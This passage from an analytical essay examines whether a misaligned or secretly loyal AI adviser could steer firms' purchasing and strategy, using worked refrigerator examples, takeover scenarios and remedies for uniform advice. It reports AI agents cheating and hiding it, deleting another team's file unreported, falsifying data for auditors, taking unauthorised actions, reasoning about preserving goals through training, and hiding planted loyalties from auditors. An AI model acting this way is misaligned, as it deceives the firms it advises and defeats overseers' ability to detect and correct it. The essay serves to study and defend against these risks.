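Here $u$ is the share of the industry's spending that comes from firms using the model, and $f$ is the share of those firms' spending that follows its advice. The tilt, $t$, is how many percentage points the model adds to the favoured option, compared with a neutral adviser.

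Suppose firms that use the model account for 40% of spending, a quarter of their spending follows its advice, and that advice raises Arctic's share of those orders from 50% to 60%. Arctic still wins 50% of the rest, so its overall share rises by $0.40\times0.25\times10=1$ point. If the industry spends $2 billion a year on refrigerators, $20 million moves from Boreal to Arctic.

All these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to each of them.

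| What changes | Use | Following | Tilt | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 25% | 10 points | 1 point |
| Firms follow the model only on small orders | 40% | 5% | 10 points | 0.2 points |
| Nearly all firms use models with the same tilt | 90% | 25% | 10 points | 2.25 points |
| The model always recommends Arctic | 40% | 25% | 50 points | 5 points |
| Most firms let the model do the purchasing | 80% | 75% | 10 points | 6 points |

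Human advisers have biases too, but different advisers' biases partly cancel out. Let firm $i$'s adviser have a tilt of $c+e_i$, where $c$ is common to all advisers and $e_i$ is specific to one. The average tilt over $n$ firms is

$$\bar t=c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i.$$

If the specific parts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as the number of firms $n$ grows, but $c$ stays the same.

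Suppose 40% of firms take advice, all firms are the same size, and each adviser is equally likely to favour Arctic or Boreal by 10 points. The table compares the typical shift (one standard deviation) with the shift from a single shared adviser that favours Arctic by 10 points.

| Firms in the industry | Firms taking advice | Typical shift, separate advisers | Shift, one shared adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
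| 10 | 4 | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 40 | 0.16 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.016 points | 1 point |

With only ten grocery chains, separate biases can still add up to half the effect of a shared one. Across thousands of firms, they almost cancel out. A shared bias also pushes firms in the same direction every year, while the combined effect of separate biases can change direction when firms change advisers.

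### Why each firm may see nothing unusual

A chain that follows the model on 20 refrigerator orders a year would choose Arctic 12 times on average, compared with 10 under a neutral adviser. The difference would not stand out, because a chain that tossed a coin for every order would choose Arctic at least 12 times in one year out of four.

This chain would need about 190 orders, or nearly ten years of purchases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point tilt at the 5% significance level. Forty chains could collect that many orders in three months by pooling their purchasing records, but competitors rarely share that information. The chains would also need to know how often a neutral adviser would recommend Arctic, which nobody knows in a real market.

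Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that good behaviour by each part of a system doesn't guarantee a good result for the whole, so somebody has to assess it. They focus mainly on effects that arise when AI systems interact. The refrigerator case is simpler because the total is just a sum, but no single firm has all the numbers needed to calculate it.

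A researcher with access to the model can test it for bias toward a supplier without records from firms. She could give it 200 invented purchasing decisions, swap the suppliers' names in half of them and count its recommendations in an afternoon. This makes a consistent bias easy to find once someone suspects it. Finding it is much harder if nobody thinks to test the affected product, such as refrigerators, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

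### The argument, premise by premise

For a misaligned model to steer an economy through its advice, five things must be true:

1. **Existence.** A widely used model has a disposition towards ends that its users did not intend.
2. **Persistence.** The disposition is present in every copy of the model and in many kinds of conversation, and it survives long enough to matter.
3. **Influence.** The model's advice changes what firms do.
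4. **Accumulation.** The changes at different firms point the same way and do not cancel out.
5. **No correction.** Developers, firms and regulators fail to notice the effect, or fail to stop it.

An accidental leaning can have a lasting effect only if the same premises hold. But accidental leanings are far better established, as the evidence on differentiation and on enthusiasm for AI showed.

### Existence: what tests of misconduct show

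There is plenty of evidence that models sometimes act against their users' intentions. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions, cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tracker's tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

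The tracker compares 20 models on 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The highest of these rates is nearly eighty times the lowest, so an industry's exposure to misconduct depends heavily on which model its firms use. The low rates suggest that developers can make cheating rare, at least in tests like these. The three Google models also differ so much that a model's developer is a poor predictor of its conduct.

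Other tests caught models being dishonest about what they had done. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Apollo Research's (2025) *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a case closer to business, in which GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation. GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

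These results are weak evidence that a model steers firms towards its own goals. An agent that cheats is usually trying to finish its task or get a high score. None of these tests found a model slanting business advice to change the wider economy.

The argument that such a model could emerge is mostly theoretical. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) reasons that developers try out huge numbers of possible ways for a model to think and keep those that score well in training. A model that sought influence would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Many goals would make influence useful, but few would match the one the developers intended.

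But developers change models gradually, so a model may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. *What failure looks like* leaves open how often influence-seeking would emerge, though Christiano considers it very plausible that it would emerge by default.

There is more direct evidence that people can deliberately train a bias into a model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a fairly small open model, to favour a particular actor under specific conditions. Influencing strategy in many industries would require a less narrow loyalty, with the model looking for opportunities to help the actor it favours in every conversation. Nobody has shown that current methods can produce such a model.

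Fortier and colleagues found that a model's existing preferences made some metaphors easier to plant than others. If strategic advice works the same way, a leaning that resembles an accidental one would be easier to plant and harder to recognise as deliberate.

### Persistence across copies, contexts and versions

Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a disposition in one copy is present in all of them, though it doesn't necessarily affect every conversation. In Apollo Research's tests, how much GPT-5 deceived depended strongly on the goals in its instructions, some of which were forceful, such as "Your only goal is X". Firms that give the model different instructions may therefore find that it behaves differently, although firms that buy the same planning software could be using the same instructions without knowing it.

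It is less clear whether dispositions survive from one version to the next. The Google models' cheating rates suggest that a new version can behave very differently from an older one. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for today will have a large influence on later, more powerful models. Developers don't plan for today's choices to last that long. OpenAI writes its behavioural guidelines for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own guidelines to change in important ways.

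A trait can survive in later models through training data, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference passed on when both models had the same starting point, but generally not when they came from different families. A trait in one developer's model may therefore be more likely to spread to that developer's later models than to its competitors' models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites this study and later work in which traits passed on even after researchers filtered the data. It also cites research in which behaviour that researchers deliberately hid in a model survived safety training.

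A preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to influence an economy. Training can also change a model's disposition more broadly than intended. The essay on secretly loyal AIs describes an experiment in which models trained on examples of insecure computer code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. A loyalty that spilled over like this would be obvious. However, the essay also cites two experiments in which models with planted loyalties behaved as intended, without such spillover.

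A model might also try to preserve its own dispositions. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. They found this in transcripts of standard tests that didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to prompt such reasoning. In some cases, the model considered that a bad action might be rewarded and become more common later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

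In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to keep its own goals, by behaving well while it believed it was in training. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its graders want. Their finding shows that a current model can reason about protecting its goals, but not how often that reasoning changes the outcome of training.

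Behavior can also spread between agents without any change to their parameters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of each other's submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted.

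The cheating carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid studied agents that shared their work on a common task. Rival grocery chains would not normally give their agents access to each other's records, but both might deal with the same supplier's agent or use the same purchasing platform. Behavior could then spread between firms that use different models.

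### Influence on decisions

The 25% figure for the share of spending that follows the model is invented, and it is the least certain part of the arithmetic. There is little evidence on how much AI advice changes what executives do. In Capgemini's survey, only 1% said they followed an AI's recommendation when it contradicted their own judgement. Small investors traded less during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that AI does affect some decisions, but an individual choosing shares is making a different kind of decision from a board setting strategy.

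Advice probably matters most when the alternatives look about equally good. A chain that sees no difference between Arctic and Boreal has little reason to reject the model's suggestion, but if Arctic charged 20% more, the finance department would object. Ordinary scrutiny therefore limits how far the model can tilt the chain's choices. It also limits the harm to the chain, which loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal options. Boreal still loses its orders, and the gain to Arctic may matter to people outside the industry.

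Strategic choices are harder to scrutinise than refrigerators, because the board never sees how the rejected option would have turned out and may not realise when it would have been much better.

Good advice could increase a model's influence. *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking systems that at first make themselves useful, for instance by giving reasonable recommendations so that more people consult them. At this stage, a firm can't distinguish such a system from a well-aligned model, because the two would behave the same way. But the need to stay useful limits how far a model can tilt its advice before customers leave for a better one.

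A model's influence is more certain when a firm lets it place orders or set prices, as in the pricing experiments, because the firm then follows the model automatically unless somebody intervenes. Agents can also go beyond what their users allowed. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation in 2026.

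### Accumulation across firms

The arithmetic assumes that other firms don't react. In practice, they may copy the firms that follow the model or avoid them. Suppose each point of spending that moves to Arctic leads other firms to move $m$ more points, and they in turn influence others to the same degree. The total is then

$$\text{shift}\times(1+m+m^2+\dots)=\frac{\text{shift}}{1-m}.$$

If copying makes $m=0.3$, the original 1 point grows to 1.4. But $m$ is negative if Arctic's order book fills up, its prices rise, and others switch to Boreal. At $m=-0.5$, the original 1 point shrinks to 0.67.

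Some effects appear only when enough firms adopt a technology. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Anyone adding up the effects of single adopters would have predicted no change. Adoption by only some firms can also affect the whole market. In Lee's own experiments, two firms running GPT were enough to stop any four-firm market from settling on stable prices.

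A more basic difficulty is that copies of a misaligned model might not work towards a common end. If the model is disposed only to seek approval in the current conversation, one copy tries to please the first chain's strategist and another tries to please her rival. Across the industry, their efforts mostly cancel out. The cheating researchers have observed looks more like this approval-seeking than a shared plan for the economy. The effects accumulate only if every copy favours the same thing outside the conversation, such as one supplier, one country or more automation.

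A loyalty deliberately planted in a model meets this condition because all copies serve the same principal. An accidental bias towards AI software also meets it.

An accumulated effect can matter more to some firms than to others. The $20 million shift is 1% of what the industry spends on refrigerators, and it adds 2% to Arctic's sales. If Arctic were a small company with $40 million in sales, the same amount would increase its sales by half. A tilt too small to matter to grocers could therefore decide which of their suppliers survived.

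### Detection and correction

Competition between AI advisers is unlikely to remove a model's slight bias toward one of several equally good suppliers. Chains that use a neutral model earn no more than chains that follow the biased one, so the biased model doesn't lose customers, and its bias would have to be corrected through testing.

Researchers can sometimes find a model's hidden objective when they have enough access. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a secret objective into a model and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth failed, and it could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data. A grocery chain that buys access to a commercial model has the same limited access as the fourth team.

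Lamerton and Roger found much the same with their planted loyalties. Auditors who could only use the models could not tell them from ordinary ones, and asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what kind to look for. These results are about narrow loyalties in small models, and a loyalty that affected advice to thousands of firms would leave more evidence.

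Test results are also less informative when models reason about the tests. OpenAI reports that, by the end of training that rewarded capability, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what was being rewarded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. Some models also misjudged what a test rewarded. A model that behaves well in an evaluation may therefore behave differently when a strategist consults it.

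Finding misconduct may not be enough to stop it. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the shared record labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A company that catches one purchasing agent favouring Arctic should therefore check what its other agents have seen.

For planted loyalties, the essay on secretly loyal AIs is more optimistic. It gives several reasons why they should be easier to defend against than misalignment that arises in training:

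- **The list of suspects is short.** The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority people whom a model might secretly serve, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes insiders at AI companies. Auditors could test a model for favouritism towards each of them.
- **Defenders can repeat the attack.** If they know how someone planted a loyalty, they can make their own test model and learn what signs to look for.
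- **Removing the culprit helps.** A company can dismiss the responsible employee and train the model again, whereas misalignment that arose in training may simply return.
- **Other developers' models can serve as a check.** They probably don't have the same loyalty.

The essay warns that the last defence would fail if one company moved far ahead of the rest, which it describes as more likely than not. The short list may also be incomplete for business advice. A loyalty meant to help someone gain power would serve a head of state or a chief executive, but any large supplier could profit from purchasing advice tilted in its favour.

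Concentration also has benefits. If firms use only a few models, researchers can study each one more closely. Christiano agrees in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. A developer that finds a bias can also correct every copy in one update, which would be impossible with thousands of separately biased consultants. But the developer may be unwilling to correct a bias that favours its own business.

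### Scenarios of economic influence

The best-known accounts of how AI could gain control of an economy mostly describe something broader than biased advice, and several don't require a misaligned adviser.

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. Companies raise their reported profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People get richer for a while and disagree about whether anything is wrong. Meanwhile, human judgement has less and less influence on events.

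The second part adds influence-seeking systems. After these systems have been useful for a time, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a crisis in which many automated systems fail together and people can't recover. Such a failure could be much worse than a steady tilt. In the refrigerator example, a 10-point tilt moves 1% of spending. If every decision that followed the model suddenly went the same way, 5% would move. If firms using the model also accounted for 80% of spending and let it decide three quarters of their purchases, 30% would move.

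Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. It works so well that companies let it run their operations, and firms that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and expand production until they use up resources that people need. No particular system has to be hostile, since competitors would replace any company that slowed down. The scenario depends more on firms coming to make decisions in the same way than on a shared bias in what they choose.

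Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also argue that people could lose influence without hostile AI or a single dramatic advance. Ordinary incentives would lead companies and governments to rely on AI step by step, until the systems that run society no longer depended on people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines an economic version, in which AI displaces human workers, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. This could happen even if no model had a hidden disposition.

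Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more concerned with people who would use AI to take power. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) presents such coups, including ones by companies, as a danger that could be comparable to misalignment. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research, pass their loyalty on to later models and eventually seize power for their principal. Business advice could give the principal money or useful information along the way, but the scenario depends much more on control of AI development.

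| Scenario | What drives it | Does it need a misaligned or secretly loyal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first part | Pursuit of goals that are easy to measure | Not one that seeks influence |
| Christiano, second part | Influence-seeking systems that fail together | Yes, probably many |
| Critch | Competition between automated companies | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Ordinary incentives to replace people | No |
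| Davidson | People who want power | Yes, a secretly loyal one |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. Building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and customers with money to spend, and a society whose workers can't afford necessities may have trouble supplying them. This objection is much weaker if automated companies can supply and pay each other, as in Critch's story.

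Another criticism of Davidson's scenario is that a plot has to remain secret while many people have reasons to expose it. *AI Integrity* notes that an insider caught tampering with a model would risk prosecution, and a government would risk sanctions. Neither threat would deter a misaligned model, which would instead face retraining or removal, but such a model would also have no human principal to profit from the firms it advised.

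## Ways to keep advice varied and how well they work

A remedy for similar advice should reduce the number of grocery chains that choose the same city when all ten adopt it. Many measures make one firm's memo more original but leave the ten chains' decisions as alike as before.

### Longer lists and unusual prompts

The easiest measure is to ask for many options before choosing any. In the product experiments, ideas varied more within one long list than across separate sessions, so a strategist who asks for thirty cities will probably see some that a request for three would miss. A longer list leads firms to different choices only if their strategists choose from it by their own criteria. If ten strategists get much the same thirty cities and take whichever one the model ranks first, they will still choose the same city.

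Formatting instructions in a prompt can also affect variety. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the least varied ideas came from a prompt with strict formatting rules, such as a ban on titles and colons. A rigid company template might narrow a list of ideas in the same way, though texts in the same format may also just have more similar embeddings.

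Other prompts are designed to steer a model away from its usual answers. Carichon and colleagues tested 25 prompts on five models. Some prompts used established creativity methods, such as brainstorming or design thinking, while others were blunt requests for wild ideas outside the usual categories. Both kinds produced more novel ideas than plain prompts, and some of the short, blunt requests did better than most of the elaborate methods.

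That is useful to a single firm, but novelty here means distance from the ideas that the plain prompts produced. If ten chains' ideas all move the same distance in the same direction, each idea counts as novel, but the chains are no less alike. When the researchers added a surprising adjective to a brief, the ideas became more novel but less varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt had a modest benefit across 15 models. One prompt told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and they did not test the quality of the new metaphors.

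Telling a model to avoid its usual answer probably works less well when every firm does it, because models tend to share a second choice as well as a first. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as naming a tree. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventors named other than Edison, 95% were Tesla.

Asking for something unusual helps more, but many models still give the same answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, compared with four when he asked for any fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, so the effective number of fruits was about three. Neely reports the same problem in Collier's tests of everyday advice, where models told to avoid the obvious answer gave the same second answer.

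Information that nobody else supplied, such as details of the user's situation, did change the advice in Collier's tests. Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Fortier and colleagues gave models nature-themed metaphors as examples, the new metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. A chain that includes examples from its own history might therefore shift the advice in its own direction, but if ten chains used a software vendor's standard examples, the advice to all of them would shift in the same direction.

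*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) proposes showing users the AI consensus and letting them adjust how far they move from it. It cites engineering design research in which analogies too close to the problem limited novelty and those too far from it were of little use. An advantage over a standard prompt is that users choose the direction themselves.

### Randomness from outside the model

A firm could also make the model's answers more random, but the available settings are unreliable. Raising the temperature had no clear effect in the experiments on choosing differently, and many services seem to ignore the setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, which should make answers nearly identical, answers from 47 of the 105 services varied as much as before. These services included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

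Another sampling method, min-p, excludes words that are much less likely than the model's top choice. This is supposed to make higher temperatures safe. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p barely reduced repetition. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, human ratings collected by the method's developers show no advantage over ordinary sampling in variety or quality.

A more dependable method is to have the model list good options and then draw one at random outside it. Suppose two chains get the same five cities, worth $10 million, $9.8 million, $9.6 million, $9.4 million and $9.2 million to a chain that has the city to itself. If both take the top city, they always collide. If each draws at random, they collide 20% of the time and give up $0.4 million each on average. When sharing a city costs each chain $L$ million, random choice leaves both better off if

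$$0.4+0.2L<L,$$

which means whenever $L$ is more than $0.5 million. With a wider gap between the best city and the rest, the draw could easily cost more than it saves.

If firms use randomness to vary the advice they get, its source has to be private. *The Same Dice*, published on the site Artificial Wasteland, describes an experiment with 320 copies of one Claude model, in groups of forty. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, all forty copies in the first group said 37. Another group was told to give a number that few others would choose, and 18 of its members said 60. Many of them had calculated their answer from a session identifier that they could all see. Copies that each received a private token gave 32 different numbers, about as many as forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would produce. The site is the work of Claude instances, so this is an illustration more than strong evidence, but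 planning software that gives every customer the same "random" seed could have the same fault.

Randomness also makes advice less consistent. Two managers at one chain could ask the same question and get recommendations for different cities, and a board may find it hard to defend a choice made at random. Making the random choice only once, at the end, and recording the shortlist would limit the confusion.

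### Writing a view before seeing the model's

If managers write down their own choice and reasons before they consult the model, they at least record the private knowledge that could lead their firms to different strategies. The closest evidence is the Estimize experiment, in which hiding other people's forecasts made individuals less accurate but their average more accurate. Because the experiment hid human forecasts rather than a model's advice, it supports the idea only by analogy.

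Writing down a view before consulting the model keeps strategies varied only if strategists sometimes stick with that view. A strategist who recommends Tulsa, then switches to Raleigh after reading the model's fluent case for it, has added nothing to the industry's variety, though she may have made a better decision. Boards could ask to see both versions and the reason for any change. The practice takes some time and gives managers' own judgement more influence, even when that judgement is poor.

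### Several suppliers

Parikh measured how much variety a range of models offers by giving each model one vote per question and comparing the results with American students' first answers in an earlier study. Over 14 categories, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. One-word answers are very different from strategic advice, but using them avoids the problems of comparing texts.

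Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives a limit on what more suppliers can achieve. Let $h$ be the share of the variation in advice that comes from clients' own circumstances, $\rho$ the share of the remainder that all models have in common, and $H$ the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. With many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers approaches

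$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho+(1-\rho)H]}.$$

Kohli sets $\rho$ at 0.48, based on earlier research, and assumes $h$ is 0.4. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for clients whose own circumstances matter twice as much.

| Suppliers | Effective number, $h=0.4$ | Effective number, $h=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| One has 80% of users ($H=0.66$) | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Business market with four suppliers ($H=0.28$) | 2.7 | 8.0 |
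| Unlimited equal suppliers ($H=0$) | 3.5 | 10.4 |

In this model, making better use of firms' private information keeps advice more varied than adding any number of suppliers does. But this is difficult to achieve, since the earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much a firm's details change the advice.

A firm can also average several models' answers, which has the same drawback as the majority votes described earlier. Suppose four models estimate a new store's annual sales, each with a typical error of $1 million, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The typical error of the average is

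$$\sqrt{0.6+\frac{0.4}{4}}\approx 0.84,$$

or $840,000. If four chains each average the same four models, each cuts its error by 16%, but all four now have the same estimate and will be too optimistic about the same stores. If each chain used a different model, their errors would have a correlation of only 0.6. The error in the four chains' average estimate would be $840,000 either way.

A firm that consults several models can keep more of the benefit by looking at the range of their answers as well as the average. If three models predict a profit in Raleigh and one predicts a loss, the board has a reason to investigate, and its findings may differ from its rivals'.

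### What developers can change

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the study did not test any changes to training, and that better prompts, which developers can add without involving the user, already help somewhat.

Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied example answers would directly solve the problem, because the models they trained mostly kept preferences from pretraining. But later training can clearly change how much a model's answers vary. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The earlier model gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor did so in only 7. The successor had both further training and a new reinforcement learning method, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered.

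Unusual answers can also be wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most distinctive answers in the census, but only 15 of the 22 that no other model gave were valid. Most of the invalid ones, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, did not fit the category. Reasoning before answering often improves quality, but it made the answers of 22 of the 25 models more conventional.

Developers could test a model's advice on many clients at once. They could invent a thousand grocers with different warehouses, budgets and customers, ask the model to recommend a city for each, and compare the spread of recommendations with the spread of the cities that suit them best. Grading each answer separately would miss convergence, because ten well-argued recommendations of Raleigh would all get full marks. Repeating the test on every new version would reveal changes in the advice before thousands of real firms acted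 on it. The test would work only in simulated markets or on past decisions with known results, because it is otherwise hard to know which cities are best.

### Synchronized selling in wealth management

Kohli's main contribution is a simulation of AI agents that manage investments for many clients. Each agent forms a view of the market, proposes a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Many agents also follow automatic rules, such as selling shares when prices become volatile or when a client has lost 15%. In the baseline, agents manage 5% of the market.

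Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. In the baseline, this fall was about 1.4%. The table shows how several interventions changed the fall and clients' risk-adjusted annual returns.

| Measure | Change in the market fall | Change in clients' returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers | About 0% | No clear change |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | +0.41 points |
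| Strong random noise in views | +12% | −2.26 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% | No clear change |
| A cap on agents' daily trading in stress | −35% | No clear change |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 points |

Changing suppliers had no effect because the models' views mostly moved money from one share to another. The whole market fell when automatic rules made many agents reduce their shareholdings at the same time, whichever model they used. More personalised views reduced crowding into particular shares by 10% to 15%, though.

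The best remedy also depended on the agents' rule for selling. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying the settings cut the fall by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. When they sold in response to losses, slower trading cut the fall by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

Grocers have similar rules for closing stores. Ten chains could consult ten different models and still close stores in the same month if they all close any store that loses money for two years. Varying that threshold or staggering the closures might help suppliers and workers more than subscribing to another AI model.

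The simulation is better evidence of how the effects arise than of how large they are, because its agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models and it covers only 20 large American companies. The combined measures cut the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions. The gain in clients' returns was not reliable, so the safer conclusion is that the measures did not measurably reduce those returns.

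### What supervisors could monitor

According to Kohli, authorities including the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions have identified herding or concentration as ways AI could threaten financial stability. Kohli proposes that supervisors measure AI agents' combined trading, require varied risk settings and staged sales, and cap the agents' trading during market stress. Market-wide trading halts would remain as a backstop, but they take effect late.

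Monitoring suppliers' market shares would not be enough, because concentration among suppliers did not help predict the worst falls across Kohli's 240 simulated economies. An index based on agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in the economies held back for testing. Platforms could report encrypted totals with a little random noise added, so that supervisors would never see a client's trades.

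The closest equivalent for grocers is a count of planned openings and closures by city, which a competition authority could collect in confidence.

Protecting each client conflicts with protecting the market. A rule to sell after a 15% loss may suit every client individually, but varying it to protect the market means that some clients sell earlier or later than the standard advice. Supervisors would have to accept that similar clients get somewhat different advice.

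### Which measures would weaken a steering model

Suppose again that a model has a hidden bias towards Arctic's refrigerators over Boreal's equally good ones. Prompts for unusual ideas offer little protection, because the same model still produces the suggestions. Tossing a coin between the two suppliers removes the bias completely if both are on the shortlist. A model that draws up the shortlist could leave Boreal off, so the chain should get the names from another source.

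If managers write down their own views before consulting the model, an auditor can later compare those notes with their final choices. The comparison would show, for example, if managers at many chains started out evenly divided between options but mostly chose the same one after consulting the model.

Using several suppliers limits the damage from one compromised model. In Kohli's simulation, false information that reached only the dominant supplier's agents, 80% of the total, lowered the market by 1.05%. When it reached only one of ten equal suppliers, the market fell 0.19%. When it reached every supplier, diversification made almost no difference, but the combined trading measures cut the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%. Those measures would also slow a steering model that tried to trigger a sudden sale, but they would not stop a slow bias towards one supplier.

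Majority voting only partly offsets one model's bias. Suppose three models judge the refrigerators, two of them choose at random, and the third picks Arctic 60% of the time. The third model decides the vote whenever the others disagree, which is half the time, so Arctic wins 55% of the votes. If the chains were instead split evenly among the three models, Arctic would win only about 53% of the orders. Voting works much better when one option is clearly superior, because the two unbiased models will usually agree on it.
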